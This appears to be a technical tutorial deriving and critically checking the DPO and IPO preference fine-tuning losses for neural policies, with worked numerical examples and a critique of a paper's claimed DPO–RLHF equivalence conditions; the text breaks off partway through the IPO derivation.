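# Deriving and Checking Preference Fine-Tuning Losses for Neural Policies

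## The setting: comparisons, policies and what a guarantee says

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, in most cases, to imitate example answers. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and record which response in each pair a person or a judging model prefers. They then make responses of the preferred kind more probable by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to lower a loss, which is a single number computed from the model's probabilities and the recorded preferences.

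Two losses of this kind have shaped the field. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), and *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced identity preference optimization (IPO). Both derivations assume that the model can give any response any probability, which no neural network can do. How much of each derivation holds without this assumption matters to anyone choosing or defending such a loss.

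Laboratories now use these losses as one stage among several. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, then DPO. DPO is the last stage before release for the larger model.

### Comparisons and where they come from

Suppose a prompt x asks for a one-sentence summary of a letter, and there are three responses. Response y₁ is vague, y₂ is accurate but wordy, and y₃ is accurate and short. A policy π is a model that gives each response y a probability π(y | x), given the prompt. A language model is a policy that writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice.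 *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defends this as a reasonable simplification.

The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference fine-tuning. The data policy μ is the distribution from which the compared responses come. In the original DPO recipe, the two are the same because developers sample both responses from the reference policy and then ask people which is better. Rafailov and colleagues also wanted to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced the responses is unavailable, they fit a reference policy to the preferred responses. Azar and colleagues define μ and π_ref as separate policies from the start.

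The standard analysis assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from one distribution μ, but current practice can depart from this. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on preference data from *Olmo 3* (2025), which pairs a response from the model Qwen3-32B with one from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B. The two responses therefore come from different distributions, and neither model is the reference policy.

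A comparison dataset is a list of n triples (x, y_w, y_l): a prompt, the response that the rater preferred, and the other one. Raters disagree, so behind the data stands a probability p*(y ≻ y′ | x) that a rater picked at random prefers y to y′. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that a reward function r generates these probabilities:

p*(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

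Equivalently, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ equal the difference of their rewards. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual motivation, which is that this formula follows exactly if a rater perceives each reward with independent Gumbel noise and picks the larger total.

Suppose the three summaries have rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4. Raters then prefer y₂ to y₁ two times in three, y₃ to y₂ two times in three, and y₃ to y₁ four times in five. The first two figures determine the third, so the data can contradict the assumption. If raters preferred y₃ to y₁ only 60 percent of the time and the other two figures stayed the same, no three rewards could reproduce the data. Adding the same constant to all three rewards changes none of the probabilities, so comparisons determine the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

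### The objective and two-stage RLHF

A policy that chased reward alone would put everything on y₃. The usual goal is more cautious. The KL-regularized objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x comes from a distribution ρ of prompts and y from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the policies agree and grows as π moves away. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty (Azar and colleagues write τ). Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for having a penalty at all: it keeps the policy near the responses on which the learned reward is accurate, and it preserves variety in what the model writes.

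If the policy may be anything, the maximizer of J is π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Each response keeps its reference probability times a factor that grows with its reward, and a rescaling makes the total 1. For the three summaries, with a reference policy that favours the vague one, this gives:

| Response | Reward | π_ref | π* at β = 1 | π* at β = 0.5 | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
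| y₁, vague | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| y₂, accurate, wordy | ln 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| y₃, accurate, short | ln 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The last column gives an invented data policy, as if the comparisons came from a better model that rarely writes vague summaries. At β = 1 the optimum has J = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and the reference policy, whose penalty is zero, has J ≈ 0.52.

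Two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) first fits a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model, which means minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). It then puts the fitted reward into the objective J and maximizes J by reinforcement learning, commonly with proximal policy optimization. The reinforcement learning stage takes a lot of compute because the policy has to generate new responses throughout. DPO and IPO skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, DPO with a logistic loss and IPO with a squared loss.

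### Tabular and neural policies

The formula for π* holds when the policy is unrestricted. The policy class Π is the set of policies that a given architecture can express by varying its weights. The tabular policy class contains all policies, so each response probability can be set freely, as if in a table with one entry per response.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, responses of exactly ten tokens. A tabular policy needs a free number for all but one of them, since their probabilities sum to 1. No model has nearly that many weights. The models of Xu and colleagues have a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. This gives 17 billion possible two-token responses, more than twice the number of weights in the 8-billion model, and about 30,000 times as many three-token responses as the 70-billion model has weights.

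A smooth map from d weights to m response probabilities traces out a surface of at most d dimensions, so when d is far below m, almost every policy lies off the surface. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) start from this fact in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. The responses share weights, so a training step that raises the probability of one generally changes the probabilities of many others, including responses that no rater saw.

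The count does not show that the particular policy π* lies off the surface. That it lies on it is a separate assumption, realizability:

π* ∈ Π.

Realizability can hold or fail for a policy class with a single weight θ. One such class multiplies the reference probabilities of y₁, y₂ and y₃ by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), and then rescales. At θ = ln 2 the factors are 1, 2 and 4, which gives π* at β = 1, so realizability holds. A second class uses the factors e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, as Gopalan and colleagues do in an example with a uniform reference policy. Matching the proportions 1 : 2 : 4 would require both e^θ = 1/4 and e^(−θ) = 1/2, which is impossible, so realizability fails at β = 1. It also fails for every other choice of β.

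Both are instances of the log-linear class, π_θ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ is a fixed list of features of the response. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) states that realizability for this class means the reward is linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. There is no such simple test of realizability for a network whose features also change during training.

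Two-stage RLHF makes the assumption twice, once for the reward model's class and once for the policy's. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), with exact optimization RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy class is too small, and DPO does at least as well as RLHF when only the reward class is too small.

### Population loss and empirical loss

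Write ℓ(π; x, y, y′) for the loss on one comparison in which the rater preferred y to y′. The empirical loss is the average over the data in hand:

L_n(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(π; xᵢ, y_w,ᵢ, y_l,ᵢ).

The population loss is the same average with unlimited data, free of sampling error. Here x comes from ρ, and y and y′ come from μ:

L(π) = E[p*(y ≻ y′ | x) · ℓ(π; x, y, y′) + p*(y′ ≻ y | x) · ℓ(π; x, y′, y)].

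They can differ a lot. Raters prefer y₃ to y₁ with probability 0.8, but four comparisons of this pair will all favour y₃ with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The empirical loss then treats the preference as unanimous. When responses are long, a dataset rarely contains the same pair more than once.

Minimizing the population loss would remove this error but not others. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss of DPO with separate terms for sampling error, for the limits of the network, and for preferences that no reward function can reproduce. The last two are forms of misspecification, which means that the model class does not contain the truth it is fitted to. More comparisons shrink the sampling term and a larger network shrinks the network term, but neither affects the preference term.

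### Coverage

Comparisons carry information only about the responses that appear in them. The weakest requirement is support coverage, which means that the data policy can produce every response the policy can produce.

If π(y | x) > 0, then μ(y | x) > 0.

With μ = (0.5, 0.5, 0), this condition fails for π*, which gives y₃ a probability of one half. No comparison involves y₃, so the comparisons don't constrain its reward. Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a single minimizer under a condition of this type, that μ and π_ref have the same support.

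Support coverage treats a probability of 0.01 and one of 10⁻⁴⁰ alike, though a dataset of realistic size will contain no response of the rarer kind. Finer conditions bound a ratio. All-policy coverage with constant C requires

π(y | x)/μ(y | x) ≤ C for every policy π in Π and all x and y.

Single-policy coverage requires the same bound only for π_c, the policy one wants to compete with:

π_c(y | x)/μ(y | x) ≤ C for all x and y.

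The tabular class includes a policy that always writes the vague summary y₁. Under the table's μ, this policy's ratio is 1/0.01, so all-policy coverage needs C = 100. C = 25 is enough to compete with π* at β = 1, and C = 1.03 is enough to match a policy that splits its probability evenly between y₂ and y₃.

The ratio matters because it limits how much a learned reward's error can grow from the data to the policy. If the reward has mean squared error ε over responses from μ, its mean squared error over responses from π is at most Cε. For example, if the learned reward is wrong by 1 on y₁ and exact elsewhere, its mean squared error is 0.01 under μ but 1, a hundred times as much, under the policy that always writes y₁.

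Definitions vary between papers, so constants from different theorems are not always comparable. Song and colleagues use the largest ratio, as above. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the ratio's average over responses from the policy. For π* in the example, the average is about 6.9, while the largest ratio is 25. Both papers assume in their main results that the data policy is the reference policy.

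The tabular class satisfies realizability because it contains π* by definition, but among 10⁴⁷ responses at least one must have μ(y | x) ≤ 10⁻⁴⁷, so all-policy coverage over that class requires C ≥ 10⁴⁷. A smaller class can only lower this constant, though it may exclude π* and so violate realizability.

### The form of a guarantee

A guarantee for a preference loss combines these pieces. Under named assumptions on the preferences, the policy class and the data, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

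J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ B,

where π_c is the comparison policy and B is a stated amount, often one that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the data. The size of B needs a yardstick. In the running example the reference policy falls short of π* by only 0.17, so a guarantee with B = 0.2 would be true of a developer who did no training at all.

Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO with π_c = π* and B of order C√ε. They assume Bradley–Terry preferences with bounded rewards, all-policy coverage with constant C, and a DPO policy whose implied reward has mean squared error at most ε on the data distribution. Because they assume this accuracy, the number of comparisons does not appear in the bound.

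Huang and colleagues start from the comparisons instead. For a modified DPO loss, with β tuned to the comparison policy, they obtain

B ≲ V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(|Π|/δ)/n).

Rewards lie between 0 and R, with R at least 1, and V ≥ R bounds the differences between the rewards that policies in the class imply. C is the averaged single-policy coverage of π_c, |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and ≲ hides a constant factor. The guarantee assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and realizability for its own objective, which has a different penalty. Its J is expected reward with no KL term, so its left-hand side also differs from that of Song and colleagues' guarantee.

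If a policy has 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, log |Π| can be as large as 9 × 10¹⁰. The bound excludes nothing until it drops below the full range of the rewards, which takes around 5 × 10¹² comparisons even with R = V = C = 1, up to the hidden constant. A subtler measure of the size of the class could lower this number. As it stands, the formula is a poor guide to how much data to collect, but it does show how the amount depends on the other quantities. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons, and so does offsetting a fourfold loss of coverage.

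When realizability fails, a bound can often still hold with an extra term. Kim and colleagues note that their results for DPO with freshly sampled pairs then have an additive error. An error caused by the limits of the class does not shrink as n grows. In the three-summary example, an error of 0.17 would be enough to cancel all the possible gain from training.

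## Deriving DPO and marking each assumption

The derivation of DPO solves the KL-regularized objective in closed form, then inverts the solution to express the reward as a function of the policy. Most of its six lines hold for a neural policy as well as for a tabular one. Lines 3 and 6 rely on being able to choose every response probability freely.

### From the objective to the optimal policy

Line 1 writes the expected reward and the penalty as one average over responses:

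J(π) = E_x Σ_y π(y | x) · [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))].

This needs π_ref(y | x) > 0 wherever π(y | x) > 0, because the penalty is infinite otherwise. Language models satisfy the condition in principle, since their output layer gives every token a positive probability.

Line 2 rewrites the bracket. Write r as β log exp(r/β), merge the logarithms, and multiply and divide by the partition function Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). The result is

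J(π) = β E_x[log Z(x)] − β E_x[KL(π(· | x) ‖ π*(· | x))],

where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x).

The objective is therefore a constant minus β times the policy's divergence from π*, the exponentially tilted reference policy. This step holds for any policy class, provided that β > 0 and Z(x) is finite. Bounded rewards guarantee that Z(x) is finite. For the three summaries at β = 1, Z = 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 · 2 + 0.25 · 4 = 2, so the constant is ln 2, which is the value of J at the optimum. The reference policy falls short of this value by 0.17, which equals its divergence from π*.

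Line 3 reads off the optimum. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies agree, so

argmax J = π*.

This requires realizability, π* ∈ Π. Rafailov and colleagues state the assumption in an appendix, where they derive the optimum for "a general non-parametric policy class". A tabular policy can reach its optimum on each prompt separately, but a network may not be able to, because it uses the same weights for all prompts. If Π does not contain π*, line 2 still holds, and the best policy in the class is the one with the smallest average KL(π ‖ π*). The derivation does not show that DPO finds that policy, and in general it does not.

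### From the optimal policy to the loss

Line 4 takes logarithms in the formula for π* and solves for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

This requires finite rewards and π_ref(y | x) > 0 for every response whose reward we want. The first term is the implicit reward of π*. We cannot compute the second term in practice because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

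Line 5 puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears twice with opposite signs and cancels:

p*(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − β log(π*(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x))).

The DPO loss assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, but Z(x) cancels whenever preferences depend on the rewards only through their difference. A different function of the difference would lead to a different loss by the same derivation. If raters could also mark both responses as unacceptable, their answers would depend on the absolute level of the reward, and Z(x) would stay in the formula. Z(x) also cancels when Rafailov and colleagues extend the derivation to rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model. In that model, people pick each response as best with probability proportional to exp(r), then pick the best of the rest the same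 way, and so on.

Line 6 replaces the unknown π* by a policy π that training can vary, and chooses the π that makes the recorded labels most probable:

L_DPO(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)))].

Lines 4 and 5 are statements about one particular policy. Line 6 is a method of estimation, and it needs its own justification. Take a pair (y, y′) that raters order with probability p = p*(y ≻ y′ | x), and let h be the difference between the implicit rewards of y and y′. With unlimited data, the average loss on the pair is

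p · log(1 + e^(−h)) + (1 − p) · log(1 + e^h).

The second term comes from the raters who chose y′. The sum has a single minimum at h = log(p/(1 − p)), which under Bradley–Terry is the true difference in reward. The policy π* reaches this minimum on every pair. If the data have full support, meaning that the data policy can produce every response, these differences determine π, because its probabilities must sum to 1. So with full support, π* is the only minimizer of the population loss, provided that it is in the class.

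The gradient shows how training gets there. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, Rafailov and colleagues obtain

∇L_DPO = −β E[σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)) · (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))].

Each comparison raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, weighted by the factor σ(·). This weight is 1/2 at the start, when π = π_ref, and shrinks as the implicit rewards come to agree with the label. A baseline that raised log π(y_w | x) and lowered log π(y_l | x) without this weight produced summaries that were mostly one word repeated. The formula above, from the main text of the 2023 preprint, is correct, but the preprint's appendix swaps the two responses inside σ, which would put the most weight on pairs that the policy already orders correctly.

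The loss uses four log-probabilities per comparison, two of which come from the frozen reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so a small error in an estimated reward can greatly change the policy.

### A worked example

Take three responses A, B and C with rewards 1, 0 and −1, a uniform reference policy and β = 1.

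| Response | Reward | π_ref | π_ref · exp(r) | π* | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.906 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| B | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| C | −1 | 0.333 | 0.123 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 1.362, and dividing each entry by Z gives π*. The implicit rewards are the original rewards minus log Z, which is 0.309, so the rewards of neighbouring responses still differ by exactly 1.

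Raters prefer A to B with probability σ(1) = 0.731. On this pair, the population loss is 0.693 at the reference policy, where the implicit rewards are equal. The loss falls to 0.582 when the rewards differ by 1 and rises to 0.665 when they differ by 2, because separating A and B too strongly increases the loss on the 27 percent of labels that favour B. If every label favoured A, a larger difference would always lower the loss, so the difference could grow without limit.

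### Every reward, by some model

We can also read line 4 in reverse, starting from any policy with full support and taking its implicit reward as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues ask whether some rewards cannot be written this way. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, which comparisons cannot detect. They prove that equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy, so a method that learns from comparisons needs to find only one reward in the right equivalence class.

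Their Theorem 1 assumes π_ref(y | x) > 0 for all prompts and responses, and β > 0. It states that every equivalence class contains a reward of the form

β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) "for some model" π.

The proof takes any reward r in the class and subtracts β log Z(x), which depends only on the prompt. The new reward is therefore equivalent to r, and by line 4 it equals the implicit reward of π*. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward. Suppose two policies π and π′ have implicit rewards that differ by f(x). Then π′(y | x) = π(y | x) exp(f(x)/β), and summing over y gives exp(f(x)/β) = 1, so f(x) = 0. In the worked example, the implicit reward (0.691, −0.309, −1.309) is the member of the class whose partition function is 1.

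For a fixed prompt with m possible responses, the theorem matches m rewards, defined up to an additive constant, with m probabilities that sum to 1, so both sides have m − 1 free numbers. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that the reparameterization "does not constrain the class of learned reward models". This is true when π ranges over all policies with full support. The theorem's "some model" is one of these policies, and the network in use may have no setting of its weights that produces it.

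The one-weight class that applies the factors e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1 to A, B and C shows the gap. Its implicit rewards are βθ · (1, −1, 0), up to a constant. As θ varies, these cover a single line in the two-dimensional space of reward classes. The rewards (1, 0, −1) are not on that line for any θ or β. By Theorem 1, some policy does represent them, namely π* in the table, but this class does not contain it. A language model has the same kind of limitation, with far more weights and responses. Its architecture therefore limits which rewards DPO can fit, and Theorem 1 is no evidence that this limit is harmless.

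### Agreement without Bradley–Terry

The derivation used Bradley–Terry preferences in line 5, but the agreement between DPO and two-stage RLHF does not depend on them. Azar and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 4. Let p* be any preference probabilities for which the reward-fitting loss

−E[p*(y ≻ y′ | x) log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))]

has a minimizer. Then the optimal policy for DPO is the same as the optimal policy for the KL-regularized objective with that fitted reward.

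To prove this, let π_r be the optimal policy for a reward r. By line 4, the differences in r equal the differences in the implicit reward of π_r, so the reward-fitting loss at r equals the DPO loss at π_r. Every policy with full support is π_r for some r, such as its own implicit reward. If some policy had a lower DPO loss than π_r at the best r, its implicit reward would fit the comparisons better than the best r, a contradiction.

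No rewards can reproduce the earlier preferences of two in three for each pair of neighbouring summaries and 60 percent for y₃ against y₁. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are about −0.37, 0 and 0.37. They predict 59 percent for the neighbouring pairs and 68 percent for y₃ against y₁, so they miss all three figures. With the reference policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and β = 1, both methods use these poorly fitting rewards and arrive at the policy (0.36, 0.26, 0.38). The fitted rewards also depend on how often each pair appears in the data. If the summaries were sampled from the data policy (0.01, 0.49, 0.50), both methods would arrive at about (0.35, 0.22, 0.43).

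The proposition has two conditions, and both are hard to meet in practice. One is that every policy must correspond to a reward in the class that RLHF fits, and every reward in that class must correspond to a policy. Tabular classes meet this condition, but a separate reward network and policy network generally do not.

The other condition is that a minimizer exists. On a finite set of responses, one exists if the data policy produces all of them and every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. No minimizer exists if raters always prefer y to y′, because the fit keeps improving as the reward difference grows. Azar and colleagues point out that the optimal policy in this limit gives y′ probability zero whatever the value of β. They suggest that two-stage RLHF may suffer less from this in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite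 and the policy closer to the reference.

The controlled experiment in the original DPO paper falls outside the proposition for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions from a version of GPT-2 large for each of 25,000 film review openings, formed six pairs per opening, and labelled each pair by which completion a sentiment classifier scored higher. These labels are deterministic, so an unrestricted reward fit has no minimizer. DPO still reached higher reward at every level of KL divergence than reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), even when PPO used the classifier's true scores. If PPO had maximized J exactly with the true reward, no other method could have beaten it. The result is therefore good evidence that DPO was the better optimizer in that setting, but the equivalence theorem does not explain it.

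### Must the optimal policy rank the preferred response first?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argue that the derivation hides a further assumption. For a comparison in which people prefer y_w to y_l, let

δ_π = log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x)

measure how strongly a policy favours the preferred response, and let Δr > 0 be the difference in true reward. Line 4 gives

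δ_π* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where δ_ref is the value for the reference policy. If δ_ref is negative enough, δ_π* is negative too, and the optimal policy gives the worse response the higher probability. According to Yang and colleagues, DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this never happens, that is, if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every comparison in the data. When the condition fails, they say, DPO pursues an advantage relative to the reference policy and RLHF does not.

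The substitution in line 5 cannot depend on this condition, because line 4 is an identity whatever the sign of δ_π*. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this at the start of their appendix of proofs. There they base the claim on the fact that the loss −log σ(β(δ_π − δ_ref)) always falls as δ_π rises, so the DPO optimum is at δ_π → ∞, while the RLHF optimum is finite.

That argument leaves out the raters who disagree. Under Bradley–Terry preferences with a finite reward gap, a fraction 1 − σ(Δr) of the labels on any pair rank the lower-reward response first, and the population loss includes a term for them. Azar and colleagues write the loss with both orders, and it is minimized at β(δ_π − δ_ref) = Δr, the RLHF optimum. If the labels were unanimous, δ_π would diverge to infinity on every pair, including those that satisfy the ranking condition. So the condition does not distinguish cases where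 the methods agree from cases where they differ.

The same gap appears in the formal proof that the condition is necessary. It starts from π* on a pair that violates the condition, raises δ_π by 2ε, and finds that the loss changes by a positive multiple of

log(σ(Δr)/σ(Δr + 2βε)) < 0.

So π* would not be the minimizer. But this formula does not contain δ_ref, and the violated condition plays no part in it. The same steps would show that π* fails to minimize the loss when the condition holds, which contradicts the other half of the theorem. With the reversed labels included, the derivative at ε = 0 is

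2β · [−σ(Δr)(1 − σ(Δr)) + (1 − σ(Δr))σ(Δr)] = 0,

as it should be at a minimum. For a tabular policy and the population loss, then, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum whether or not it ranks the responses correctly.

What survives is a fact about the objective that both methods share. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and the reference policy gives the better one 0.1 and the worse one 0.9. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 1, the optimum gives the better response

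0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 0.23.

Raters prefer that response 73 percent of the time, yet the optimal policy writes the other one three times out of four. With rewards of 1 and 0, J is 0.16 at this optimum, 0.10 at the reference policy and −0.01 at an even split. The population DPO loss ranks the three policies in the same order, with values of 0.582, 0.693 and 0.696. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in another appendix that RLHF also misranks in such cases and call its answer the optimal trade-off. That description applies equally to DPO. A developer who dislikes the trade-off can lower β. In this example, the optimal policy favors the better response once β is below 1/ln 9 ≈ 0.46, and at β = 0.4 it gives that response a probability of 0.58.

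Yang and colleagues also report that, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, 45.5 percent of the pairs in a public preference dataset violate their condition. The average of Δr/β is 0.20, while δ_ref has a standard deviation of 46.69. That average implies a mean reward gap of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would make raters prefer the better response only 50.5 percent of the time, so the scores they used are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. Rescaling them would lower the 45.5 percent figure, though perhaps not by much, because the spread in δ_ref is so large. Much of that spread may come from length. If each extra token lowers the log-probability by about one unit, a response 47 tokens longer than its rival has a log-probability about one standard deviation lower, regardless of quality. Ranking whole responses by probability is therefore only a rough guide to the quality of what a model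 writes.

Their point about training dynamics is stronger. As δ_π rises from a very negative δ_ref towards zero, the weight in the DPO gradient shrinks, and training may stall while the policy still favours the worse response. At β = 0.1 and δ_ref = −10, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27 by the time δ_π reaches zero, which is a mild slowdown. At δ_ref = −46.69, it falls to 0.009. DPO on one-sided labels will make slow progress on such pairs, though much of this slowness is the intended effect of the KL penalty.

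### Constrained Preference Optimization

Someone who wants the preferred response to come out on top has to ask for it in the objective. Yang and colleagues do so with Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO, an abbreviation that others use for contrastive preference optimization). They add a reward for correct ranking:

J(π) + γ E[δ_π], with γ > 0.

For a prompt with a single comparison, setting the derivative to zero gives

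β(δ_π − δ_ref) = Δr + γ · (1/π(y_w | x) + 1/π(y_l | x)).

They solve this for Δr and substitute it into the Bradley–Terry formula, as in line 5. The last term would make the loss awkward to optimize, so they replace the policy's probabilities in it by those of the reference policy. The result is the DPO loss with a fixed margin m for each pair:

L_CPO(π) = −E[log σ(β(δ_π − δ_ref) − m)], where m = γ · (1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)).

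At the population minimum, δ_π = δ_ref + (Δr + m)/β, so a large enough γ makes δ_π positive on every pair. In the example with reference probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, any γ above 0.108 is enough. At γ = 0.25, the value used in the experiments, the policy gives the better response a probability of 0.83.

The loss works as intended, but its link to the objective is weak. With γ > 0 and a tabular policy, the objective has no maximum. As π(y_l | x) goes to zero, −γ log π(y_l | x) grows without limit, while the expected reward and the KL penalty stay finite. This term is convex, which undermines Yang and colleagues' assumption that the objective is strictly concave and so has a unique optimum. The first-order condition can therefore describe a local maximum at best. In the example at γ = 0.25, that local maximum gives the better response a probability of 0.45, which still ranks the pair wrongly,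 while the loss built from reference probabilities gives it 0.83. The paper's bound on the error from using reference probabilities requires γ to be below 0.007 here, far less than the 0.108 needed to rank the pair correctly.

The margin also becomes impossibly large for responses of realistic length. A reply of 100 tokens with an average token probability of one half has a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so at γ = 0.25 the margin would exceed 10²⁹. No policy could meet it, so every pair would keep a gradient weight of 1. Training would then just raise one log-probability and lower the other, without the weighting that Rafailov and colleagues found important. The reported runs presumably used a rescaled margin, and anyone implementing the method would need to settle this first.

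Yang and colleagues propose a variant that imposes δ_π ≥ γ as a hard constraint. Since the reward gap is unknown, they set the margin as if the gap were zero. They prove only that the δ_π learned with the resulting loss is at least as large as the constrained optimum, though they call the loss equivalent to the constrained problem. In the example with γ = 0.25, the constrained optimum gives the better response a probability of 0.56, and the loss without its smoothing gives it 0.78. They have not tested this variant.

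CPO's benchmark results are encouraging. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6 percent of comparisons on Arena-Hard, while DPO won 28.9 percent. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-corrected figures were 26.6 percent for CPO and 25.1 percent for DPO. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues first damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used 20 percent of the data for this, CPO scored 27.6 percent and DPO 17.2 percent. A method that moves further from a bad reference policy should do better than one tied to it, and two-stage RLHF with the same β would also be tied to it. The experiments include neither RLHF nor DPO with a smaller β, so they don't show whether CPO has any benefit beyond that of a weaker penalty.

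Yang and colleagues also ran DPO with every negative δ_ref replaced by zero. The population minimum of that loss ranks every pair correctly, as CPO's does when γ is large enough. This modified DPO scored 23.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with the length correction, against 34.0 for CPO under the same judge. Since both methods can rank every pair correctly at the optimum, something else in the margin must account for the ten-point difference.

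## Deriving IPO and seeing what survives for a neural policy

DPO and two-stage RLHF train a policy to get high reward under the reward function that best explains the comparisons. IPO trains a policy to win comparisons often, so its optimum differs from DPO's even for a tabular policy with unlimited data. Unlike the DPO derivation, the IPO derivation has a step that requires the two responses in a pair to be independent draws from the same distribution.

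### The ΨPO objective

Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives that they call ΨPO. Let Ψ be any function on the interval from 0 to 1 that never decreases. The objective is

E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′ | x))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x comes from ρ, y from the policy π and y′ from the data policy μ. The argument treats each prompt separately, so the formulas below leave out x. Define

g(y) = E[Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′))], with y′ from μ.

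The objective is then the KL-regularized objective with g as the reward, and the first three lines of the DPO derivation give its optimum over all policies:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/β).

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under Bradley–Terry preferences, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average cancels in the rescaling because it is the same for every y, so the optimum is the target policy of RLHF and DPO. For the three summaries with rewards 0, ln 2 and ln 4 and the data policy (0.01, 0.49, 0.50), the average reward is 1.03 and g is (−1.03, −0.34, 0.35), with neighbouring values still differing by ln 2.

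This agreement holds only under the Bradley–Terry model. Without it, DPO and two-stage RLHF still share an optimum, but the log-odds version of ΨPO can have a different one.

### How near-certain preferences cancel the penalty

The log-odds grow without limit as a preference approaches certainty. Raising a preference from 99 to 99.9 percent adds 2.31 to the log-odds, as much as raising it from 50 to 91 percent, and at 100 percent the log-odds are infinite. The KL penalty for putting all the probability on a response y is finite. It equals β · log(1/π_ref(y)), which is 6.9 when β = 10 and π_ref(y) = 1/2. An infinite gain exceeds this penalty for every β, so the losing response gets probability zero.

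Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but they all look certain in a dataset with one label per pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's minimizer on such data does not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Trained models still resemble their reference policies, which the paper attributes to constraints outside the loss, such as early stopping and weight decay. The result describes the minimizer, which a short training run may never approach.

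### From the identity function to a squared loss

Azar and colleagues' remedy is to choose a bounded Ψ, and the simplest is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) is then the win rate against the data policy,

p*(y ≻ μ) = E[p*(y ≻ y′)], with y′ from μ,

which is the probability that a rater prefers y to a response drawn from μ. In the running example, the win rates of the three summaries are 0.27, 0.42 and 0.58.

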